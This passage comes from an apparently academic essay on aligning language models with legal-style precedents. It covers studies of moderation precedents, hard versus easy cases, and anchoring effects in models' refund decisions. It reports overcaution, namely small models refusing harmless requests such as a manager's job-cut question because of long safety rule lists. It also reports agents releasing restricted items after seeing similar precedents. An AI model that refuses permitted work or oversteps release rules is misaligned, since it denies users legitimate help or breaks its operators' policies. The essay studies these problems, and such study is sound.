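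In four of the five groups, requiring decisions to follow the chosen precedents matched the actual decisions more often than written guidelines did. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents and 21 to 33 points when a language model chose them. In those four groups, the improvement largely disappeared when people saw the same precedents but could decide as they liked.

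The records included comments that moderators had left alone, the equivalent of court files on shops that nobody sued. A random sample of the records therefore already includes routine conduct. The sample imperfectly represents ordinary behaviour because Chen and Zhang left out communities whose moderators nearly always made the same decision. The test also measured agreement with past decisions, so a community with unfair moderators would have scored just as well.

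Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, proposes combining cases with general principles. Members of the public would choose principles, such as fairness, and a language model would generate situations where it is unclear what a principle requires. People would then decide those situations and explain why, and their answers would guide the model in similar situations. Caputo objects that Feng and colleagues' method varies only what experts already consider important, so if no expert mentions a player's age, its repository won't show whether age matters.

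Caputo's proposal deliberately favours hard cases. Drawing on Hart, Caputo wants the generated cases to fill in a rule's vague edges, such as whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers a ceremonial vehicle. A model could just as easily generate clear cases, such as a lorry in the park. If people disagreed about those, the developers would learn that the principle was less clear than they had thought. The proposal still needs experiments to show whether it works.

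### Whether a capable model needs easy cases

There is a good argument for focusing on hard cases. A large language model has already been trained on millions of descriptions of ordinary life and has probably learned that a shop may not leave a spill on the floor for five hours. People's time is limited, and close cases reveal the most about where a line runs. The networks that Steging and colleagues trained on near misses also handled clear failures well. On this view, court decisions concentrate on the cases where a model most needs examples.

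A model also has to recognise when a case is not hard. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, found that small language models became less helpful with harmless requests when they had a long list of safety rules to consult. A manager who asks how to eliminate jobs at a company might get a refusal because of the word "eliminate". Training with short rules and example cases caused fewer needless refusals than training with detailed rules, though some loss of helpfulness remained. This supports the use of cases, but most of the training requests were ones a model should refuse. The models were also small and are now old, so current ones may make this mistake less often.

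Adding easy cases can change how a model decides close ones, though. Yao and colleagues gave seven language models a borderline request alongside past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts. When shown three cases that clearly deserved a refund, such as a flat with no running water, it never approved the guest's request, because ten minutes of hot water now looked like a minor inconvenience. When shown three cases that clearly didn't deserve one, it approved the request in all six attempts.

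When the past cases were shown without their outcomes, all six of the Claude and GPT models in the study approved fewer requests next to clear approvals than next to clear denials, by 13 to 41 percentage points. A legal assistant that saw three five-hour spills might similarly excuse a twenty-minute spill too readily. Including the correct outcomes didn't simply remove the problem. DeepSeek approved 52% of all requests with no past cases, 40% next to clear approvals with their outcomes, and 32% next to clear denials with theirs.

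The past cases in this experiment were near-copies of the request, and the models saw them while making the decision, not during training. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related problem in small models that decide which items to release. After a model correctly released one item, it was more likely to release a similar but restricted one. Stating each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of this effect. A collection of legal cases could similarly state the fact that decides each easy case, such as the landlord having given 24 hours' notice, which could make a model less likely to rely on superficial resemblance.

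Developers can add routine cases easily, but they should include clear examples on both sides of a rule and test the trained model on close cases as well as easy ones. A balanced set of examples would still give the wrong base rate, so developers who want a model to estimate how often landlords break a rule must get that figure from another source, such as a survey of tenants.
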